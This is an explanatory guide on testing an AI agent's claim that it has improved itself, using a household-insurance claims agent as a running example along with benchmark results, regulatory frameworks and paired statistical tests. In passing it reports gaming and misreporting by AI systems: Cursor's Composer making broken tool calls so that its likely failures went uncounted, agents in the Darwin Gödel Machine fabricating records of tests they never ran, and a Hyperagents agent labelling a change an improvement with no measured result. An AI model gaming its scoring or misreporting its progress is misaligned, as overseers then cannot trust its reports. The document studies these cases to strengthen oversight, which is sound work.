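# Evidence to require before trusting an AI system's report that it has improved

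## How an AI system comes to report that it has improved

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading documents, calling other software and acting on the results. Some agents also change themselves after release by rewriting their own instructions or notes, adding to their own code, or supplying the data for further training of the model, with little or no human work on each change. The idea of machines that improve themselves dates from the 1960s. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes such agents as now moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

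The change usually comes with a statement that the system works better than before. An improvement is self-reported when that statement comes from the system itself, the program that scores it or the company that supplies it. Suppose an insurer has bought an agent to handle household water-damage claims. The agent reads each claim and decides whether to pay it, refuse it or refer it to a person. The supplier then writes that the agent has improved itself overnight, and gives a figure for the improvement. Whether the insurer should believe this depends a good deal on what changed and where the figure came from.

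### What can change in a deployed system

Ren and colleagues divide an agent into the model and the structure around it, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control code. Any of these can change.

The weights are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. The insurer's supplier might retrain the model each month on the decisions of senior claims handlers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs the new version through test suites before release. The cycle takes about five hours, so a customer may use several versions in one day.

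The prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives with every task. The claims agent's prompt might gain a line telling it to request a plumber's report on any claim above £2,000. Warp makes software for programmers, and its guide *Build a self-improving agent* sets up a scheduled agent that studies how staff corrected other agents and then proposes new wording for those agents' instruction files. It submits each proposal as a pull request, an edit that someone must accept before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* recommends the arrangement as a pattern anyone can use.

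Memory is what the agent stores between tasks, for instance a note that one repair firm always quotes without tax. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the stored notes. The customer chooses whether the new notes take effect at once or wait for review.

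Tools are other programs that the agent can call, and its code determines when it calls them. The claims agent might gain a tool that checks whether a policy was in force on the day of the leak. A change to its code might then make it run that check before examining any photographs.

Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes as self-improvement. An agent that does better late in a long session because it still has the earlier exchanges in view loses that advantage when the session ends. They also note that changes to the system around the model are typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights. Undoing a change requires a saved copy of the earlier state. The old version is a frozen copy of the whole system from before the change, including its prompt, memory, tools, code and weights, and the new version is the whole system after the change. A supplier that saved the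 old weights but let the memory keep changing no longer has the old version.

### The keep-if-better loop

Many of these systems choose their changes by testing them. Langfuse (2026) describes autoresearch, a script of about 630 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. One agent edits a file, a second routine runs the edited file and scores the result, and the edit stays only if the score rises. Karpathy reported about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. A similar loop at the insurer's supplier might run as follows.

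1. Engineers choose 200 closed claims and record the decision that a senior handler reached on each. These claims are the selection set, the tasks whose scores will decide which changes survive.
2. The old version works through the 200 claims and a grader marks its answers. A grader is whatever decides that an answer is right: a program, a person or another model. Here it is a short program that compares the agent's decision with the handler's. The old version scores 144 out of 200, or 72%.
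3. A language model, often the same one that powers the agent, reads the failures and proposes a change.
4. The changed agent works through the same 200 claims, and the grader marks them again.
5. If the total has risen, the change stays and the next attempt builds on it. Otherwise the loop discards it.
6. The loop proposes another change and carries on until someone stops it. By morning it has tried 100 changes and kept seven, and the score stands at 166 out of 200, or 83%.

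The grader produces the score when it marks an answer. Anyone who picked the claims, wrote the comparison program or can edit the results file has some control over that score. In the insurer's case, the engineers control all of these and the agent controls only its answers, as it should be. This separation is easy to lose. Cursor's team at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Because a discarded example carried no penalty, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it influence which of its failures counted. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

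Scores also change when nothing has improved. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same version may get a claim right on one run and wrong on the next. A different set of 200 claims might also have been easier or harder. Both kinds of variation are noise. For a version that is right 72% of the time in the long run, the random choice of 200 claims typically shifts the score by about three points. A loop that keeps every version with a higher score will therefore keep some that scored higher only by chance.

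For that reason, the selection set cannot also be used to prove the improvement. A held-out test consists of tasks that nobody used to make or choose the change. A sealed test is stricter, because neither the system nor its builders can see the tasks or the detailed scores. The insurer could create one by locking away another batch of closed claims that the supplier has never handled.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor

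The best-known working example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical system, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses tests instead.

The researchers began with one simple coding agent, which had tools for running commands and for viewing and editing files. The model inside it stayed frozen. In each of 80 rounds, the procedure picked an agent from an archive, and that agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The procedure then scored the resulting agent on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Unlike a strict keep-if-better loop, the procedure also archived weaker agents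 if they could still edit code, because later modifications of a poor agent sometimes produce an excellent one. The scores affected which agents were picked for further modification and which one the researchers presented at the end. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing which agents to modify or for keeping the archive.

Over these rounds the system rewrote its editing tool, which had originally handled whole files, so that it could view a file by lines and replace single passages. Later agents also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account when making new ones, and had a model pick the best.

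Zhang and colleagues measured the gains on two benchmarks. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages, and SWE-bench contains tasks that require repairs to real Python projects. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI published in 2024 and stopped using as a measure of coding ability in February 2026.

| Where the agent evolved | Where it took the test | First agent | Best agent | Had the search used these tasks? |
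|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench subsets | 20.0% | 50.0% | Yes |
| Polyglot | 50 Polyglot tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% | Yes |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | Mostly not |
| SWE-bench | Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | No |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% | No |

The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 16.5 on the full benchmark, so about two thirds of the gain held up on a set of largely unfamiliar tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot without having seen it, which is hard to explain unless it had become better at programming. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, at 4.5 points. Sakana AI, which took part in the project, also acknowledges in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that some of the agents fabricated records of tests they had never run.

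The follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence. It extended the method beyond coding and let the agents rewrite the part of themselves that proposes changes. The researchers ran each experiment five times and withheld a separate set of test tasks from the agents until the final evaluation. The test was held out but not sealed, because the researchers held the tasks themselves. In the main experiments, the agents again had no control over scoring or selection.

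In one experiment, the agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. Their median score on the test papers rose from 0 to 0.710. According to the paper reporting the experiment, the zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. A fairer comparison is with an existing hand-built reviewer agent, which scored 0.630. In another experiment, the agents wrote reward functions, the formulas from which a simulated robot learns by trial and error. They practised on making a four-legged robot walk forward and were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267.

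A control run helps to rule out the possibility that any hundred attempts would produce something better. When the researchers froze the part that proposes changes, the median score stayed at 0 for paper review and reached only 0.213 for the robot. Self-improvement can therefore be real, but its apparent size depends heavily on the starting point. When they began with a capable, purpose-built grader of mathematical proofs, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. A firm whose agent already works should probably expect a gain closer to those four percentage points than to the large rise from zero.

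### Three statements behind "it improved"

By the time news of an improvement reaches a board, it may rest on any of three quite different things.

Some reports of improvement come from the agent itself. The claims agent may write in its log that it now decides claims more accurately. A language model generates that sentence the same way it generates any other, so it can write it without having measured anything. The agents in *Hyperagents* kept notes on their own progress, and two of these, written about three minutes apart, have much the same tone even though only the first reports a result. The first recorded that accuracy on paper review had dropped to 52%, from 61% for an earlier generation. In the second, which was labelled an improvement, the agent wrote that it had "CORRECTED" its instructions and gave a target of 62–64%.

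Another is the loop's score on its selection set, such as the insurer's 166 out of 200. This score is a measurement, but the loop chose its seven changes because they raised it, so it tends to overstate their benefit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks is a score of this type, and its 30.7% on the full benchmark better indicates what the agent could do.

Finally, the report may come from a supplier. It may draw on a selection-set score, a held-out test or a trial with customers, and the supplier chooses which figure to print and how to express it. The insurer's supplier could truthfully advertise the increase from 144 to 166 correct decisions as 11 points more accuracy, 15% more correct decisions or 39% fewer errors.

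Real announcements also vary widely. Anthropic reports that completion rates at Harvey, a company that sells AI for legal work, "went up ~6x in their tests", but gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks. Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reward rose nearly fortyfold, from 12,121 to 483,019, over seven runs of a simulated amusement park. It also acknowledges that an agent that learns nothing may still do better on a later attempt by chance. In a press release, RELAI (2026), which sells software for improving agents, credits its product with raising a financial-services agent's "validation score" from 39% to 80%. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for the tasks that guide their choices during development, so a buyer should ask whether this is a selection-set score.

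Cursor's figures are much smaller. In an A/B test, which gives some live users the old version and others the new one, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not state the number of users or the margin of error, so the gains could be noise. Even so, a comparison of two versions in real use is closer to what a customer needs to know than a sixfold rise from an unknown base.

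### Who does what inside the organisation

Four groups deal with an AI system's report that it has improved. The board decides whether the organisation will rely on the new version and how much risk it accepts in doing so. Directors do not run tests, but they can refuse to act until someone has. The compliance team works out what the law, the regulator and existing contracts require of the change, turns these requirements into conditions, and keeps records showing whether the organisation met them. Model validators are technical staff who test the claim by running both versions and looking for reasons why the gain might be false. Internal audit then checks that compliance and the validators followed the agreed procedure, repeats a sample of their work and reports to the board. In a small insurer one person may hold two of these jobs, but no validator should have helped to build the improvement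 or have a bonus that depends on it.

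## Writing down the claim and the acceptance rule before testing

Suppose the insurer has since extended its agent from water damage to all household claims, including claims for injuries to visitors or tenants. According to the agent's latest monthly report, accuracy rose from 81% to 89% because the agent "learned from 12,000 past cases". These figures are separate from the overnight run on 200 water-damage claims. The board asks the validators to check them.

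The validators cannot start yet because they don't know which version scored 81%, whether both versions decided the same claims, or who determined the right answers. The sentence also combines two assertions, that the agent improved and that the past cases caused the improvement, which could have had another cause. The supplier may well have good answers, but until it writes them down, it could reconcile almost any test result with the claim.

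### One model, two scores on the same day

A well-known claim from September 2026 had the same gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that its new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That same day, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

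Most of the difference comes from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and carries information from one step to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

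| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" effort and 45 at "high". Effort changes the score a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, which can't be inferred from the percentages.

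Both headline figures are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its maker's own features. A firm choosing between suppliers needs the Standard score of 62.7%, while one that has already chosen OpenAI and will use those features may care more about the Provider Adapter score of 99.9%.

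According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points, which is still very large, but the popular comparison put it at 92. About 40% of the apparent improvement therefore came from changing the test. OpenAI had itself shown in July how much such changes could matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on Sol of retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations.

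A claim is testable if someone else could repeat the test and find the claim false. "Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is not testable in this sense, because a laboratory that got 17.5% might have used a different harness at low effort. If the claim also specified the harness, the effort level and the set of games, a score of 17.5% under those conditions would be evidence against it. The insurer's supplier could create the same confusion by giving the new version more time per insurance claim, or a fuller set of documents, and attributing the higher score to learning.

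### What the claim has to specify

A testable claim starts with a list of everything that changed between the two versions, including changes that nobody considers relevant. The supplier may think only the change to the agent's memory matters, but if the agent also moved to a newer language model, the model could explain the better score.

The claim also has to identify the frozen copy that serves as the old version, rather than rely on a figure from an earlier report. If the 81% dates from last winter, it may reflect a different mix of claims and a different grader. The rise to 89% could then be due to changes in the test as much as changes in the system.

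The cases also need a definition that states what kinds of claim will be included, what period they will come from, how the validators will choose them, and the grounds for leaving a claim out. If the supplier can discard "unusual" claims after seeing the answers, it will be tempted to label the failures as unusual.

The agent's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 claims, decides 800 itself and refers 200 to a person. It gets 712 of the 800 right, and senior handlers agree that 98 of the 200 referrals were needed.

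- If the score covers only the claims that the agent decided, it is 712 out of 800, or 89%.
- If a referral counts as right only when the handlers agree with it, the score is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%.
- If every referral counts as right, the score is 912 out of 1,000, or 91%.

So a supplier could announce a rise from 81% to 89% without changing the agent, by dropping referrals from the calculation. The form has to specify how to count referrals and claims on which the agent crashes or gives no answer.

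The form should include the size of the gain in percentage points, along with the money, time and staff hours it requires. An agent that attempts every claim five times and picks the most common answer may be more accurate, but not by enough to justify the extra resources.

Finally, the form lists what must not get worse, because an overall score can hide a serious decline in a small group. If one household claim in twenty involves an injury, a 20-point fall in accuracy on injury claims lowers the overall figure by only one point. The agent could still show an overall gain of 8 points if it did about 9.5 points better on all other claims.

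### Why the rule comes before the result

The claim form defines the test. The acceptance rule, written before anyone has seen a score, defines which results will lead the insurer to accept the claim, reject it or leave it undecided.

Without such a rule, people tend to settle on the standard after seeing the numbers. Say the test shows a gain of 2 points. Somebody notices that storm claims improved by 9, and somebody else points out that the sample contained many difficult subsidence cases. Both may be right, but nobody would have looked for these details if the gain had been 8 points. Searching through results also produces false discoveries. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure, and the insurer looks at ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

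Medicine offers some evidence on how much this matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two found one. Other things also changed in those years, including the treatments that comparison groups received, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

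A rule fixed in advance can turn out to be bad. For example, the validators might discover halfway through testing that the grader has been marking correct refusals as errors. They can change the rule if they record what they changed, when and why, and then test on fresh cases. The 9-point gain on storm claims may be real, and the supplier can submit it as a new claim, also to be tested on fresh cases.

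### Rules that already work this way

A harder objection is that some models change too often for any compliance team to write a form for each version. Cursor, for example, produces a new version of its coding model about every five hours. Medical device regulators dealt with a slower version of this problem by approving a type of change once, together with the test that each change of that type has to pass.

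The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device that uses AI, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application each time. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. The Federal Register notice of the earlier version (2024) lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2025 version keeps this structure. According to the National Law Review, the method has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for each modification.

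The manufacturer may make only the changes listed in the plan, and only in the way the plan describes, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. An insurer could adopt nearly the same rule. Its plan might let the supplier add notes drawn from closed household claims to the agent's memory, as long as each new version passes the agreed test. A new tool or a different language model would fall outside the plan and need a separate form.

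Such a plan suits changes that someone can foresee, but an agent that rewrites its own code may come up with a change that nobody described. The FDA has not settled how to treat devices built on generative AI, which includes the large language models inside agents. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, though it raises the possibility of devices that continually adjust after release.

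The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

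These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The insurer's agent is probably not high-risk in any case, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of household claims.

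Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound development of a bank's model begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Validation generally comes before first use, and the bank compares the model's output with real outcomes and with performance thresholds it has already set. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys from a supplier. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which older policies and contracts may still cite.

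The 2026 guidance is not enforceable, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A supplier that describes its claims agent as compliant with the guidance is therefore offering very little assurance. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

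The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that covers AI agents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's point that validating a system once may not be enough when new prompts, model updates or a supplier's modifications can change its behaviour. This applies directly to self-improving systems. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

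ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard published in 2019, sets general requirements for organisations that confirm other people's claims, in any industry. It defines a claim as information that the client declares, and distinguishes verification, which concerns results that already exist, from validation, which concerns an intended future use. "The new version scored 89% on these claims" needs verification, while "The new version will handle next year's claims more accurately" needs validation and much more evidence. Bank supervisors use "validation" more broadly, for the whole process of checking a model. The standard contains no tests for AI; a separate programme for each field has to supply the criteria.

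### How the stakes set the bar

None of these texts gives a figure for how large a gain an insurer should require or how sure it should be of that gain. The insurer has to work out both from what a mistake would cost.

The minimum gain can be partly calculated from costs. Say the insurer handles 40,000 household claims a year, and a wrong decision costs it £120 on average in rework, complaints and overpayments. Each point of accuracy gained prevents 400 wrong decisions, saving £48,000 a year. The new version consults a longer set of notes each time, which adds £1.80 per claim, or £72,000 a year. Testing and changing over cost another £72,000, so the new version needs to save £144,000 to pay for itself in the first year, which takes a gain of 3 points. The gain in the agent's report would be worth £384,000 a year.

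How certain the insurer needs to be depends on how the harm of adopting a version that is no better compares with the harm of rejecting one that is. Let p be the probability that the improvement is real, B the benefit of adopting a real improvement and L the loss from adopting a false one. Adopting the new version is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that p has to exceed L ÷ (L + B). For an agent that drafts letters for staff to correct, L and B may be about equal, so p only has to exceed 50%. If a false improvement would do 19 times as much harm as a real one would do good, p has to exceed 95%. Nobody knows L and B precisely, and a statistical test does not produce p directly, since p also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. The formula mainly helps a board see how quickly the required probability rises as L grows relative to B.

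Supervisors consider much the same factors. The Federal Reserve wants the rigour of testing to match a model's complexity and its importance to the bank. The OCC's framework, as Steptoe summarises it, sorts uses of AI into four tiers by seven factors, which don't include technical sophistication: the consequences of a decision, whether someone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC, in its examples, puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative in the tier below. The FDA's discussion paper also ties the level of scrutiny to autonomy and clinical significance.

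An insurer that cannot reach the certainty it needs can sometimes lower the stakes, for example by having the agent only recommend decisions on injury claims and letting a handler make them. This works only if the handler has the time and authority to disagree. Steptoe warns that naming a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight.

### The insurer's claim form and acceptance rule

The compliance team and the validators fill in the form with the supplier. It takes several emails to establish how the 12,000 cases changed the agent. The agent had read closed claims and written notes about them into its memory, and according to the supplier nothing else changed.

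| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version decides household claims correctly more often than the old one: 89% against 81% |
| Stated reason | Notes in memory from 12,000 closed claims |
| What changed | Memory only; the supplier confirms in writing that the prompt, tools, code and weights are the same |
| Versions | Complete frozen copies from before and after the agent wrote the notes |
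| Cases | A random sample of household claims closed in the past 12 months, none of which the supplier has ever held, with extra injury claims drawn separately |
| Set-up | Same documents, settings and time limit for both versions; neither may write new notes during the test |
| Measure | Share of all sampled claims on which the agent correctly pays, refuses or refers, with the extra injury claims weighted to their normal share |
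| Scoring rule | Two senior handlers decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settles disagreements; a referral is right only if the handlers would refer; no answer counts as wrong |
| Minimum gain | 3 percentage points |
| Cost limit | £1.80 per claim more than the old version |
| Must not get worse | Accuracy on injury claims |

The acceptance rule uses 95% confidence intervals. A test on a sample gives only an estimate of the gain, and the interval is a range around that estimate. If the validators repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gain. Before drawing the sample, the validators calculate how many claims it must include. They then apply the rule in this order.

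1. Reject the claim if the whole interval for the overall gain is below 3 points, if the whole interval for the change on injury claims is below zero, or if the new version breaks the cost limit.
2. Otherwise, accept it if the whole interval for the overall gain is above 3 points and the interval for injury claims excludes a fall of 3 points or more.
3. In all other cases the claim remains undecided. The old version stays in service, and the supplier may ask for one further test on fresh claims.

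An interval from 3.5 to 6.5 points would pass if the result for injury claims was also acceptable. The insurer could then adopt the new version, but the test would not have confirmed the 8-point gain in the agent's report, and the supplier should stop quoting that figure. An interval from 1 to 7 would leave the claim undecided, even though its midpoint is above the minimum. Even if the overall gain were exactly 8 points, the insurer would reject the new version if the interval for injury claims ran from −9 to −1.

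"Must not get worse" needs a number because no sample can prove that accuracy has not fallen at all. The insurer wanted to rule out a fall of even one point on injury claims, but a test that precise would probably need more than the roughly 2,000 it receives each year. It settled on 3 points, or 60 extra mistakes a year, as the largest fall it was willing to risk. It also considered protecting other groups, such as elderly customers and claims above £50,000, but each additional group makes it more likely that one will appear to get worse by chance. It chose to protect only injury claims because a wrongful refusal can leave someone without money for treatment, and a later correction may not undo the harm.

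The acceptance rule has a separate condition for the stated reason. The insurer will accept that the agent learned from the past cases only if the new version loses more than half of its gain when the validators remove the notes. A gain from another source would still be useful, but it would give the insurer no reason to expect further improvement from the next 12,000 cases.

The board approves the 3-point minimum and the limit on injury claims, and compliance dates the form before the validators draw any claims. The supplier gets a copy and has two weeks to object to the terms, but it does not see the claims.

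## Comparing the old version with the new one

Once compliance has dated the claim form, the validators can run the test. Both versions decide the same claims, and the validators count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything except the memory the same for both versions, and into working out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

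### Running both versions on the same claims

1. The validators restore the two frozen copies and check that the prompt, tools and code match. For the weights, which they cannot inspect, they rely on the supplier's written confirmation. They switch off the function that writes new notes.
2. For the sealed test, they draw 600 claims at random from those that the form allows.
3. Senior handlers decide the 600 claims in the way the form sets out.
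4. The validators shuffle the claims and send each one to both versions within the same hour, starting a new session every time.
5. They put all 600 claims through the old version a second time, to see how much its answers change when nothing in the system has.
6. They apply the scoring rule from the form and record, claim by claim, which versions were right.

Timing matters because many suppliers rent their language model from another company, which may update the model without changing its name. An insurer that ran the old version in March and the new one in June might be comparing different language models as well as different versions of the supplier's system. Shuffling the claims keeps a temporary problem, such as a slow server one afternoon, from falling mainly on one version's subsidence claims. A frozen copy retains nothing from one claim to the next, so if the order affects its answers,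 it isn't really frozen.

### Counting the claims that changed

The old version gets 486 of the 600 claims right, or 81%, and the new one gets 504, or 84%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 450 | 36 |
| Old version wrong | 54 | 60 |

The two versions were both right or both wrong on 510 of the 600 claims, so the difference in accuracy comes from the other 90. The new version corrected 54 of the old version's errors but made 36 new ones, for a net gain of (54 − 36) ÷ 600, or 3.0 percentage points.

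To find the uncertainty, the validators score each claim +1 if it is newly right, −1 if it is newly wrong and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain, Δ = 0.03. Their variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average. The squares are 1 for the 90 changed claims and 0 for the rest, so their average is the share of claims that changed, q = 90 ÷ 600 = 0.15.

- Variance: q − Δ² = 0.15 − 0.0009 = 0.1491
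- Standard error of the gain: √(0.1491 ÷ 600) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 points
- 95% interval: 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.58, or about −0.1 to 6.1 points

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one. If the validators had given each version its own 600 claims, one version might have received an easier batch, and the standard error would have been √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 600), or about 2.2 points. Testing both versions on the same claims removes that source of error without requiring more claims. If a supplier gives only the two percentages, the insurer can't calculate the paired standard error, so it should also ask how many cases were newly right and how many were newly wrong.

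Under the acceptance rule, an interval from −0.1 to 6.1 leaves the claim of improvement undecided, and the old version stays in service. The result is strong evidence against the agent's reported gain of 8 points, which lies outside the interval. The 36 newly wrong claims are also worth reading one by one, because if most of them involved the same kind of damage, the supplier may be able to find the note responsible.

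### What the unchanged copy shows

In its second run, the unchanged old version gets 11 claims right that it got wrong the first time, and 13 wrong that it got right. Its score falls by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8. If the unchanged copy had appeared to improve by 4 points, the validators would have had to look for a fault in the test before interpreting any other result.

An AI system's score normally varies between repeated tests, even when the system hasn't changed. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) scored the same instruction on the same 600 school maths problems in many separate runs. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%, even though they had set the model to choose its most likely next word every time. The difference came mostly from how the server grouped requests. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly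 tested agents that work through long tasks. The standard deviation between tests of the same agent ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out jobs by typing commands into a computer.

Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces this kind of noise, but it would not help the insurer much. The unchanged copy gave a different result on 24 of the 600 claims, or 4%. If the new version varies as much between runs, that variation accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.149 variance in the comparison. Five runs of each version would cut that 0.04 to a fifth and lower the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.4. More runs could not bring it below 1.3, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from which 600 claims the validators happened to draw, and only drawing more claims would reduce that. With a few dozen long tasks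 and an erratic agent, variation between runs can be the larger source of uncertainty, which is why Zeng's team tested each agent 8 or 16 times.

### How many claims the test needs

Before a test, the validators choose its power, the chance that it will detect a gain of a given size if the gain is real. The usual choice is 80%. To tell a gain of Δ from zero with that power and a 95% interval, a paired comparison needs about

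n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − Δ²) ÷ Δ²

claims, where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a gain of 3 points, with 15% of claims changing, n = 7.84 × 0.1491 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,300. An unpaired test would need about 2,500 claims for each version.

The validators chose 600 claims because they were testing a reported gain of 8 points. They guessed that the versions would differ on a fifth of the claims, in which case about 600 are enough to show that a true gain of 8 points exceeds the 3-point minimum. Showing this for a smaller gain takes a much larger sample, especially when the gain is close to the minimum. The figures below assume that the versions differ on 15% of the claims.

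| True gain | Claims needed to show a gain above zero | Claims needed to show a gain above 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 180 | 450 |
| 5 points | 460 | 2,900 |
| 4 points | 730 | 11,600 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | No number is enough |

The supplier uses its right to one further test, and the validators draw 1,500 new claims. Adding claims to the first 600 until the interval excluded zero would make a false pass more likely. Someone who checks the result after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it looks good, will pass a useless change about 14% of the time instead of 5%. New claims also matter if the supplier has learned anything about the first batch, because it could have written notes to suit those claims.

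This time 135 claims are newly right and 90 newly wrong. The gain is again 3.0 points, but the standard error has fallen to 1.0 and the interval runs from about 1 to 5. The new version is very probably better than the old one, but the claim of improvement remains undecided under the acceptance rule because the interval still includes values below 3. At £48,000 a point, the insurer would lose £96,000 in the first year if the gain were 1 point and come out £96,000 ahead if it were 5.

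The separate sample of injury claims takes longer. If the new version is no worse on them, ruling out a 3-point fall requires about 1,300 injury claims by the same formula. That is about eight months' supply, so this part of the test is still under way when the overall result arrives.

Even a narrow interval applies only to claims like those in the sample, all of which closed in the past year. Showing how the agent handles new claims would require a trial in live use.

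### Why the reported gain was larger

The sealed tests showed a gain of about 3 points, compared with 8 in the agent's report. This gap could arise without cheating. Suppose the supplier prepared several sets of notes, scored them all on the same claims and reported the best score. Even if every score was honest, the reported gain would be too high on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. The set with the best score is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new claims.

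Its expected size depends on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. For the best of K candidates, Hu and Tang give

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

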